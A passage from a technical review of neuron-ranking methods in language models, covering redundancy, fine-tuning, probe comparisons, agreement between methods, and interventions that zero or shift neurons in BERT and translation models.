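A threshold of 0.7 also does not pick out copies, since it allows an average correlation of only 0.3 within a group. Groups formed at the stricter threshold of 0.3, which requires an average correlation of about 0.7, are better evidence of duplication. This threshold still removes about 74% of BERT's neurons on the part-of-speech data, and accuracy rises slightly. About 95% of the groups contain neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. Some of this duplication follows from the design of transformers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so much of the vector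 carries over and the analysis counts the same entry again in the next layer.

Redundancy also affects claims about which layers encode a property. Durrani and colleagues found that the top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags came mostly from lower layers, and those for CCG from the last layer, except in BERT, where the top neurons came from all layers. They think one probe on all layers distinguishes the layers better than a separate probe per layer, because separate probes often score almost the same. But if several layers hold the same information, a joint probe needs only one of them, and a small advantage can determine which one it uses.

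A layer with many top-ranked neurons for a property isn't necessarily the best source for that property. In the separate probes that Dalvi and colleagues trained for the redundancy study, part-of-speech accuracy varies only between 94.6% and 96.8% across XLNet's layers 1 to 11. For CCG, XLNet's last layer scores 86.0%, the lowest of the twelve layers above the word embeddings, while layer 5 scores 92.4%. Yet most of the CCG neurons selected in the joint ranking come from the last layer. Differences in the scale of activations could produce this result.

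### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a specific task, can concentrate the information for that task in a few neurons. After fine-tuning BERT to recognise duplicate questions, Dalvi's team reached 90.8% accuracy with only 10 neurons, compared with 91.2% with all 9,984.

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, studied how fine-tuning affects what models encode about grammar. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six sentence-level tasks with identical settings and ranked the neurons again. The top 5% still tagged parts of speech with at least 94.7% accuracy in every model. The table shows the accuracy of the bottom 5% and the size of each training set as listed in the redundancy study.

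| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 2,490 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,668 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 78.8 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 5,749 | 94.6 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,349 | 94.2 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 104,743 | 94.6 | 84.3 | 10.3 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 392,702 | 93.9 | 84.8 | 41.1 |

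After fine-tuning, BERT hardly changes, but the bottom-ranked neurons in RoBERTa and especially XLNet lose much of their linguistic information. The 2023 study gives 93.2% instead of 94.9% for the bottom-ranked neurons of the original BERT, so differences of a point or two mean little here, but XLNet's losses are far larger. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the top-ranked neurons moved from higher to lower layers. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reserves the higher layers for the new task and leaves grammatical information in the lower ones.

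They attribute BERT's stability to its linguistic knowledge being more redundant than XLNet's, but the redundancy study had concluded that XLNet was more redundant. They looked at how well the lowest-ranked neurons perform, whereas the redundancy study looked at how many neurons or layers can be discarded.

Separate probes on each layer showed that the higher layers kept their linguistic information after fine-tuning on entailment, paraphrase and similarity, but lost much of it after the other three tasks. Durrani's team took this as a sign that the first group of tasks relies more on grammar. A simpler explanation may be training set size, since the three tasks that kept this information have fewer than 6,000 examples each and the other three have more than 67,000. With identical settings, a smaller training set probably means fewer updates and so less change to the model. Fine-tuning on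 equally large samples from all six tasks could separate the two explanations.

Durrani's team also removed whole layers. Removing RoBERTa's bottom six lowered its accuracy on the inference task from 86.4% to 61.6%, while removing its top six lowered it only to 84.4%. Removing BERT's bottom six lowered its accuracy less, from 84.0% to 78.4%. The team attributes this difference to BERT also having linguistic information in its higher layers. This fits the probing results, but taking out six layers removes everything they compute, so the drops in accuracy can't be explained by the loss of grammatical information alone.

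## Does a high probe score show that a ranking is good, and do the methods agree?

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and reporting the accuracy. That accuracy depends on both the probe and the neurons, and a probe can do well even with randomly selected neurons. Researchers need to test several rankings with several probes to separate the two effects. They have compared LCA with other ranking methods by exchanging the methods' probes and by counting how many top neurons the methods share.

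### Three rivals of LCA

LCA ranks neurons by the weights of a probe. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, instead ranked them by how much they improve a probe's predictions. They looked for the set *C* of at most *k* neurons that gives the correct labels of held-out words the highest probability:

$$C^{\star} = \underset{|C| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_i \log p(v_i \mid h_{i,C})$$

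Here $v_i$ is the label of word *i*, and $h_{i,C}$ holds its activations for the neurons in *C*. BERT's last layer has 768 neurons, too many to try every set. A greedy search starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that improves the set most. With an ordinary probe, even this search requires training a new probe for every candidate at each step, which is more than 37,000 probes for a list of 50 neurons.

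Torroba Hennigen's team needed to fit only one probe. For each value *v* of a property, such as past tense, they estimated the average activation vector μ*ᵥ* and a matrix Σ*ᵥ* of how the neurons vary together. They then assumed that the vectors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

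One can get a probe for neurons 5 and 80 alone by picking out their two averages and the four matching entries of each matrix. Across 36 languages, about 35 of multilingual BERT's 768 neurons were enough on average to predict a property reasonably well, and further neurons added little. FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, needed only about 10.

Probeless ranking involves no training at all. Antverg and Belinkov introduced it in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. For each value *z* of a property, they compute a neuron's average activation *q*(*z*), and they score the neuron by the differences between these averages:

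$$r_n = \sum_{z, z'} \left| q_n(z) - q_n(z') \right|$$

The last rival is intersection over union. It counts the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold δ and compares them with the set *C* of words that have the property:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_n = \frac{\left|\{w : z_n(w) > \delta\} \cap C\right|}{\left|\{w : z_n(w) > \delta\} \cup C\right|}$$

If a neuron exceeds the threshold on 500 words, 400 words have the property, and 300 words are in both groups, then 600 words are in at least one group and the score is 300/600, or 0.5. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, took this score from earlier work on explaining single neurons and used it to rank neurons for a property.

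These methods have different blind spots. The table shows roughly where four invented neurons would end up in a ranking for nouns.

| Neuron's activations | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 on nouns, near −1 or 1 equally often on other words | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Near −1 on nouns, near 1 on other words | High | High | High | Low |
| Near 0.02 on nouns, near 0.01 on other words, with almost no spread | Depends on the penalties | High | Low | High |
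| Almost the same as the top neuron's | Shares the weight | Low | High | High |

The Gaussian probe can use the first neuron because the probe can draw curved boundaries between values, while a linear probe can only separate high activations from low ones. The last row shows a side effect of the greedy search. Once the search has chosen a neuron, a near-copy adds almost nothing and ranks low, although it carries the same information.

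The Gaussian method can also miss a neuron whose activations don't follow a bell curve. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their estimates of the available information began to fall after they had added a certain number of neurons. Extra neurons can't reduce the true amount of information, so the fall must come from the probe. They therefore reported the best value reached by any subset so far.

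### Exchanging the probes

A probe's score depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking, so the score alone doesn't show whether the ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov call the failure to separate these effects the first pitfall of neuron analysis. In the usual procedure, the same probe produces the ranking and scores it, so nobody can tell whether a high score is due to the probe or the ranking.

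They separated the effects by combining two probes, linear and Gaussian, with seven rankings: the LCA, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, each in normal and reversed order, and a random order. They retrained each probe on the top neurons of each ranking, up to 150. The data covered nine languages and 13 properties, such as tense, case and gender. They tested layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, for a total of 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

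They modified the LCA ranking by sorting neurons by their average absolute weight across labels instead of merging a list for each label, because this worked better in early experiments. Their results therefore don't test the exact ranking that Dalvi's team published. They objected that the original procedure gives every label the same number of places in the ranking, even if one label has ten important neurons and another has two. This objection applies less strongly than they suggest, because the published steps divide the weight mass equally, not the number of places.

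In almost half of the settings, the results came out as one would hope. Every ranking beat random neurons, and random neurons beat every reversed ranking. The other settings showed two patterns that make no sense if the probe's accuracy measures the quality of the ranking:

- Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe with random or even reversed neurons beat the linear probe with the top LCA neurons. Most of the part-of-speech settings belong here.
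- The linear probe with random or reversed neurons beat the Gaussian probe with the top Gaussian neurons. The Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value.

A random order would look better than LCA's ranking in some settings, and better than the Gaussian ranking in others, if we compared only the final scores.

The rankings look much better when the probe stays the same. Across the settings, each probe did significantly better with the top neurons of any ranking than with random neurons, and better with random neurons than with the bottom ones. All three methods therefore sort neurons better than chance, at least for training a probe.

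With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using LCA's, even though LCA's ranking comes from a linear probe. With more neurons, LCA's ranking was better. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search misses good combinations as the set grows and passes over neurons that aren't normally distributed. The Gaussian ranking may do better with few neurons because its search avoids neurons that repeat each other, while LCA can put them at the top of its ranking. Probeless usually did worse than both.

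### Can the probe memorise the answers?

With the same ranking, the Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear one. The difference was significant for six of the seven rankings with 10 neurons and for five of them with 50 and with 150. One reason may be that it memorises individual words. Antverg and Belinkov checked for this with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every word a random label, and compared the probes by their selectivity:

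$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Suppose one probe has 95% accuracy on real labels and 80% on random ones, and another has 92% and 60%. The first is more accurate on real labels, but its selectivity is 15 points, compared with 32 for the second.

Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every setting, whatever the ranking. The Gaussian probe can memorise far more because it has more parameters. With 150 neurons, it estimates 11,325 variances and covariances for each value of a property, while the linear probe has 150 weights. Memorising helps especially with parts of speech, because many of the labels are closed classes. This is consistent with the Gaussian probe's success on parts of speech even when the ranking was reversed.

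Low selectivity proves only that a probe can memorise, not that it did so on the real task. Selectivity also describes the probe, so it can't replace a measure of the ranking. Low selectivity is still a reason to prefer comparisons that use the linear probe, and top neurons beat random neurons with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

### Accuracy and information can disagree

The choice between probes also depends on the measure of success. Accuracy counts correct answers and ignores how sure the probe was. It can also look high for no good reason. In Latin, the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen's team reached slightly over 65% on average, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well. They preferred a measure based on mutual information:

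$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{H(V) - H_p(V \mid h_C)}{H(V)}$$

*H*(*V*) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are from their frequencies alone. The second term is the average negative log-probability that the probe gives to the correct labels. A score of 1 means that the probe gives every correct label a probability of 1, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the label frequencies. The score for Latin was roughly zero.

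A highly accurate probe can score below zero. Suppose a property has two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit, and a probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.99 on 95% of words and one in a billion on the other 5%. Its average loss is about 1.5 bits, almost all from the rare mistakes, so its score is about −0.5.

Something close to this happened to the Gaussian probe when Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested it on random sets of multilingual BERT's neurons in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022). They drew 100 sets of each size for 29 combinations of language and property. They also tested their own new probe, trained on randomly changing sets of neurons so that it would work with any set. The table gives the average scores.

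| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |
| Linear, trained on all neurons | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Stańczak's probe | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Retrained for every set (6 combinations only) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The Gaussian probe was generally more accurate than both the linear probe and Stańczak's probe. But its mutual information score fell sharply as the number of neurons grew, because it assigned extremely high probabilities to its wrong answers. Which probe is best therefore depends on the measure. The linear probe's scores were negative because Stańczak and colleagues did not retrain it after setting most of the neurons to zero.

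The last row also qualifies the finding that random neurons do almost as well as selected ones. With 100 random neurons, a retrained probe recovers about 64% of the information it gets from all 768, and with 10 it recovers about an eighth. Durrani's team found gaps of only 1 to 3 points in accuracy between top and random neurons. They used other models, other tasks and larger sets of neurons, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, accuracy may make random neurons look better than they are.

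### Letting the methods vote

Nobody has a list of the neurons that truly carry a property. Fan and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce one, because different sets of neurons can carry the same property. They proposed comparing the rankings with each other instead, assuming that neurons found by several methods are more informative than neurons found by only one.

They compared six methods: LCA, Gaussian, Probeless, intersection over union, and two simpler versions of LCA, one with only the L1 penalty (lasso) and one with only the L2 penalty (ridge). They ranked each layer's neurons separately for each part of speech. For the methods that need a probe, they trained it on equal numbers of words with and without that part-of-speech tag.

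They first showed why they distrust probe accuracy. They trained a linear probe without penalties on the top neurons of four rankings and on random neurons, and averaged its accuracy over all of BERT's layers. The table shows these averages next to the two voting scores, which cover layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Ranking | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
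| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | – | – | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | – | – | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The probe is right 81% of the time with 30 random neurons and 92% of the time with 100, which is only 3 to 6 points less than with selected neurons. Fan's team interpret this as the probe memorising the task. It could equally mean that BERT's neurons carry a lot of redundant information, and we can't tell which without a control task. Either way, a high score with 100 neurons is weak evidence that the ranking is good.

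They also conclude that the test favours probe-based rankings. The evidence comes mainly from ridge, since lasso beats Probeless by at most one point. Ridge may simply be good at finding neurons that work well together.

AvgOverlap compares a method's top *s* neurons with those of each other method and averages the results. It uses intersection over union again, this time on two lists of neurons:

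$$o(m_1, m_2) = \frac{|S_{m_1} \cap S_{m_2}|}{|S_{m_1} \cup S_{m_2}|}$$

NeuronVote also takes the order into account. Each method's top neurons get points, with the most going to the first, and the neurons' total points across methods give a combined ranking. A method's score is the overlap between its own list and the top of the ranking that combines the other methods.

Suppose each method lists three neurons, with first place earning 3 points, second 2 and third 1. Method A lists neurons 1, 2 and 3, method B lists 2, 1 and 4, and method C lists 1, 5 and 2. Neuron 1 gets 8 points, neuron 2 gets 6, neuron 5 gets 2, and neurons 3 and 4 get 1 each, so the combined top three are 1, 2 and 5. If method D lists 2, 1 and 5, its NeuronVote is 1. Its overlap is 0.5 with A, 0.5 with B and 1 with C, so its AvgOverlap is 0.67. The combined list leaves out most of the neurons that only one method chose,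 which helps explain why the NeuronVote scores in the table are about twice the AvgOverlap scores.

### How 0.27 fits with "over 60%"

Fan's team report that the ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but the highest AvgOverlap in the table is 0.269. The two figures come from different calculations. Suppose two top-10 lists have six neurons in common. They share 60% of their neurons, but together they contain 14 different ones, so their intersection over union is 6/14, or 0.43. For two lists of length *s* that share *m* neurons, the formula is

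$$o = \frac{m}{2s - m}$$

An overlap of 0.269 therefore means that about 42% of the neurons are shared, and LCA's overlap of 0.258 means that about 41% are. By the same conversion, the Gaussian method shares about 16% of its neurons with the others.

The remaining gap arises because the higher figure describes the best pairs, while AvgOverlap is an average over all pairs. Probeless and LCA share up to 66% of their top neurons, and LCA and lasso up to 64%. Probeless and lasso share 55%, but most pairs share much less, and ridge shares at most 29% with any other method. The paper defines these percentages as plain intersections, but its figure for random lists is under 3%, slightly lower than the roughly 4% that plain intersections should give, so some doubt remains about the calculation.

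Even the weaker agreement is far above chance. On average, two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13 neurons (100 × 100/768), and three such lists share about 1.7. Antverg and Belinkov found more than 1.7 neurons in the top 100 of all three rankings (LCA, Gaussian and Probeless) in every setting they tested.

### Can the methods agree and still be wrong?

Agreement between methods is good evidence for a ranking if the methods would make different mistakes. But all six methods use the same activations and labels, so any problem in the data affects them all. For example, all six could wrongly rank a neuron highly for third-person singular verbs when it responds only to a final "s".

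Fan's team acknowledge that a group of similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote a method that finds something different. They plan to reduce this risk by adding methods with different theoretical bases. They consider Probeless, LCA and lasso diverse already, because Probeless uses averages and the other two use trained probes.

The mathematics suggests that the three are closer than they look. Consider a logistic probe that starts with all weights at zero, trained on *N* words of which half have the property. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the weight of neuron *n* is then

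$$\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_n} \right| = \frac{N}{4} \left| \mu_n(C) - \mu_n(\hat{C}) \right|$$

where the two terms on the right are the neuron's average activations on words with and without the property. Their difference is the Probeless score. Under an L1 penalty, a weight leaves zero only if this slope is large enough, so as one relaxes a strong penalty, the first neuron to enter the probe is the one that Probeless ranks first. Later neurons depend on which ones are already in the probe, and the two orders drift apart.

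Fan's team set both penalties to 0.01, a thousand times the value that Dalvi's team used. The strong L1 penalty may account for much of the agreement, because a penalty this strong favours neurons with large activations, as does the Probeless score.

Fan's own case study fits this explanation. It introduced MeanSelect as an example of how to evaluate a new method. MeanSelect divides the difference in averages by the neuron's range, which partly corrects for scale. It agreed with the other methods far better than random neurons did, which is unsurprising because one of those methods, Probeless, uses nearly the same formula. But MeanSelect scored lower than Probeless throughout. In the last layer, its NeuronVote score was 0.402 against Probeless's 0.515 in BERT, 0.328 against 0.580 in RoBERTa, and 0.253 against 0.497 in XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. If agreement measured only how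 informative the neurons are, correcting for scale should not have lowered the score so much. However, MeanSelect may also be a noisier score, because a range depends on just two extreme values.

The Gaussian ranking shows the opposite risk, that a useful method scores poorly in the vote. It comes last of the six rankings on lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. Yet Antverg and Belinkov found it to be the best ranking for small sets, even with a linear probe. Near-copies could explain the conflicting results, though the experiments also differ in languages and labels. If several neurons carry the same information, Probeless puts them all at the top, while the Gaussian search takes only one. A probe would then do better with the Gaussian list, even though that list matches the others less closely.

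Near-copies could also explain why the Gaussian ranking rarely picks the same neurons in different languages, which Antverg and Belinkov saw as a possible weakness. A tiny difference in the data can decide which copy the search picks. Probeless doesn't have this problem, and its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French have 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. Stańczak's team used a greedy search with their own probe and also found significant overlap between languages for number and gender, so a greedy search doesn't always hide what the languages share.

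This consistency is useful for listing all the neurons related to a property, while a greedy list is useful for finding the smallest set that predicts it. Neither the probes nor the votes show which neurons the model uses, and when Antverg and Belinkov tested that directly, the order of the methods changed again.

### Guarantees for naming a neuron

Statistical theory can answer the narrower question of how far a score measured on a limited sample can differ from the true score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked this out for methods that start from one neuron and look for the concept that describes it best. LCA and competing methods do the reverse, starting from a property and ranking the neurons. The paper's experiments also use image classifiers, not language models.

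Such a method measures the similarity between a neuron and every concept in a list, then picks the highest. Yan's team call the result faithful if the chosen concept really has a high similarity over the whole range of possible inputs. If similarity is the share of *n* images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ every measured value on a list of |*C*| concepts lies within

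$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The chosen concept can therefore be at most 2*r* worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a 95% guarantee, *r* is about 0.023, so the loss is at most 4.6 percentage points.

For intersection over union, only images that activate the neuron or contain the concept count towards *n*. If there are 600 such images, *r* rises to 0.094. In simulations, plain agreement gave the most precise estimates, but this doesn't make it the best measure, because if a concept appears in one image out of a thousand, a neuron that never activates agrees with it 99.9% of the time.

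To test whether an answer is stable, Yan and colleagues repeatedly resample the original images with replacement and run the method on each sample. They report a set of concepts instead of one, adding the most frequent answers until the set covers, for example, 95 of 100 runs. They also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, provided that this concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a clear margin. The proof treats the runs as independent, but they all draw on the same images, so if those images are unrepresentative, every run can make the same error.

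The resampling would work just as well for rankings. One could draw new sets of sentences, rank the neurons each time, and count how often each neuron is in the top 50. The bound on *r* should also apply to a ranking by intersection over union, with 768 neurons in place of 1,000 concepts. It would not apply to LCA or the Gaussian ranking, because a neuron's rank in these depends on the other neurons in the probe.

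## Does the model use the neurons that a ranking finds?

In a small network, two neurons might both have an activation of 1 on past-tense verbs and −1 on present-tense verbs. A probe can read tense equally well from either, and a ranking based on activations and labels can't distinguish them. But if the next layer multiplies the first neuron by 2 and the second by 0, only the first affects the output, and the network doesn't use the second even though it encodes tense.

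In a network this small, the weights would show whether the model uses a neuron. In a transformer, a neuron's activation mixes with hundreds of others over many further layers, so its effect on the output is hard to work out from the weights. The practical test is to change the neuron's activation and see whether the output changes. Unused information is probably common, because activations that encode one property often encode others too. For example, activations that identify a verb form also reveal its tense, whether or not anything later in the model depends on tense.

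### Phrase boundaries in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed one property at a time from the vectors of BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property, erased the directions that the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

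| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
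| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicts words slightly better after that information is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and then only carry the information along. The effect of removing it also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries made its predictions slightly worse, by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

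They also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't track importance, because the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. This claim has weaker support. The damage always increased with the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738, and removing 738 of 768 directions would ruin almost any vector. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the correlation to about 0.6, but with only six properties, neither correlation is strong evidence. The removal method also has problems. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases, but this never happened with two more precise methods.

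### Zeroing half a layer

The second half of *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* addresses the same question for individual neurons. Antverg and Belinkov took a ranking for a property such as gender, changed the top neurons in one layer of multilingual BERT for every word that has the property, and ran the remaining layers. They did this in English, Spanish and French, where an automatic tagger could analyse the predicted words.

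In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the output. It made little difference which ranking was used, or whether the neurons came from its top or its bottom. The errors that did appear were rarely of the expected kind. The model replaced words with common ones such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

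Antverg and Belinkov's result does not show that BERT ignores half of each layer. They did not mask any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had been given, and the vectors of the surrounding words were intact. A damaged vector may well be enough for such an easy task. Later layers can also repair damage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) says that this happened in models that had lost neurons in early layers, where zeroing the neurons chosen for syntax lowered accuracy by only about 3%.

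### Shifting neurons instead

The second intervention pushes neurons from one value of the property towards another. To turn a masculine word into a feminine one, Antverg and Belinkov changed each chosen neuron *n* by

$$h'_n = h_n + \alpha_n \left( q_n(z') - q_n(z) \right)$$

where $q_n(z)$ is the neuron's average activation on masculine words and $q_n(z')$ its average on feminine ones. The coefficient α*ₙ* falls from β for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest, on a logarithmic scale. They tried values of β from 1 to 12 and settled on 8. Low values changed few words, and high values caused more unrelated errors.

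A β of 8 moves a neuron's activation far beyond the average for the other gender. If the top neuron averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, the intervention adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which raises its activation on a typical masculine word to 2.6.

To judge the results, they counted how often the new prediction had the correct lemma (a word's dictionary form) but the wrong value. In a test of tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counts. A change to "make" doesn't, because it is still in the present tense, nor does a change to "prepared", because it is a different verb. The measure is a share of all predictions, and the error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong in any way.

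For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking produced the correct lemma with the wrong gender 37% of the time, with an error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same neurons did so 0% of the time, with an error rate of 1%.

Both results can hold in one network. Suppose 20 neurons each add 1 to a sum on masculine words and −1 on feminine words, and the model picks the masculine form if the sum is positive. Zeroing 19 of the 20 leaves a sum of 1, so the word stays masculine. The feminine value is 2 below the masculine one, so shifting a neuron with a coefficient of 8 lowers it by 16, from 1 to −15. If two neurons are shifted this way, they contribute −30 and the other 18 contribute 18, so the sum is −12 and the word becomes feminine. With a coefficient of 1, 11 neurons would have to be shifted to make the word feminine.

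Interventions on whole vectors show a similar contrast. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that remove a property from BERT's vectors with methods that switch its value. It used sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". It used separately trained probes to check whether each intervention had fully changed the grammatical number of the subject (completeness) and left the number of the other noun alone (selectivity). The switching methods were more complete in every layer, and they also scored higher on reliability, which combines the two measures. No method was reliable in all layers, and gains in completeness tended to reduce selectivity.

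### Which ranking changes the output most?

With shifting, the order of the neurons did matter. Shifting the top neurons of every ranking worked better than shifting random ones, and shifting the bottom neurons had no effect. The table gives the share of correct-lemma, wrong-value changes at the point where adding neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Property | Layer | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
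|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| English number | 2 | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
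| English number | 7 | 9% (50) | 7% (30) | 11% (50) |
| English number | 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |

Across all eight combinations of language and property, Probeless has the highest share in 19 of 24 settings and LCA in the other five. Probeless needs fewer neurons than LCA in 20 of the 24. This reverses the results with probes, where Probeless usually came last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to pick neurons that the model uses.

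This comparison favours Probeless, much as scoring LCA with its own probe favours LCA. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same gap. For a property with two values, the top 50 Probeless neurons move further in total than any other 50 would. The bottom Probeless neurons hardly move, so the test's design ensured that they would change nothing. A fairer comparison would scale the shifts so that every set of neurons moved the same total distance.

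The size of the push can't explain everything, though, since LCA does better on English tense in all three layers, although it uses more neurons. Probeless also has a less clear lead in other models. In XLM-R, it does better than LCA in 11 settings, worse in 8 and the same in 5. In three models trained on a single language each, it does better than both other methods in 13 of 24 settings.

Probeless also has more side effects. Its error rate was significantly higher than that of the other two rankings, and for Spanish gender in layer 2, the gap between 49% and 37% means that 12 in 100 predictions went wrong in some other way. Antverg and Belinkov take this as a sign that many of its neurons also serve other properties. That seems likely, since Probeless ranks neurons for one property at a time and its formula doesn't penalise those that respond to others. But a larger push would also cause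 more side effects, even on neurons devoted to gender.

They attribute the Gaussian ranking's poor results to its probe, which could memorise words and so made the ranking look better than it was. Another possible explanation is that some neurons are near-copies of each other. The Gaussian search picks one copy, which is enough for a probe, but changing the model's output requires outweighing the other copies, which still hold the old value. If so, the best list of neurons for reading a property differs from the best list for changing it, even when the model uses every neuron on both.

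### Steering a translation

Bau and colleagues had steered the output of their translation models three years earlier. As in their ablation tests, they intervened between encoding and decoding, but they set one or a few neurons to a chosen value instead of zero, and only at the relevant source words. With μ for the neuron's average activation, the value was presumably

$$\alpha = \mu_{to} + \beta\,(\mu_{to} - \mu_{from})$$

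The printed formula has the two averages the other way round, which for a positive β would push the neuron away from the target.

Bau's team chose these neurons using labels, as LCA does, rather than the cross-model rankings. They tagged the Spanish translations for tense, number and gender, matched each English word to its translation, and picked the encoder neurons that best predicted the Spanish word's tag. The experiment is therefore no evidence for a method that doesn't use labels.

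Changing a single neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases (820 of 1,225 words). It turned present into past in 49% of cases, and another 42% of the words lost their tense because they no longer corresponded to any tensed Spanish word. Bau and colleagues count these as partial successes, which is generous, since a word can also lose its tense when the translation deteriorates. The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Changing five neurons changed number in 37% of cases and gender in 21%, and using more neurons did not improve these results.

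Bau's team suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense. Spanish grammar may also make gender harder to change than tense. Spanish verbs have past and present forms, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the model can only change the gender by choosing another noun. In one of their examples, "partes" (parties to an agreement) became "partidos", which usually means political parties.

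Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are cherry-picked. To put "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into the present tense, they set a tense neuron to −20 in the French model and −50 in the Chinese one, far outside the LSTM's range of −1 to 1. These two results show only that a sufficiently extreme value can force a change. In the Spanish model, setting the neuron to 0 was enough to turn "apoyó" (supported) into "apoya" (supports). The model evidently relied on the neuron for that sentence, since removing its contribution changed the tense.

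### What a successful push proves

In the network of 20 neurons, pushing any two of them could flip the gender, even though the model could also do without those two. The experiment would succeed, but it would be false to call them "the gender neurons", because pushing a neuron shows only that it can affect the output, not that the model normally relies on it.

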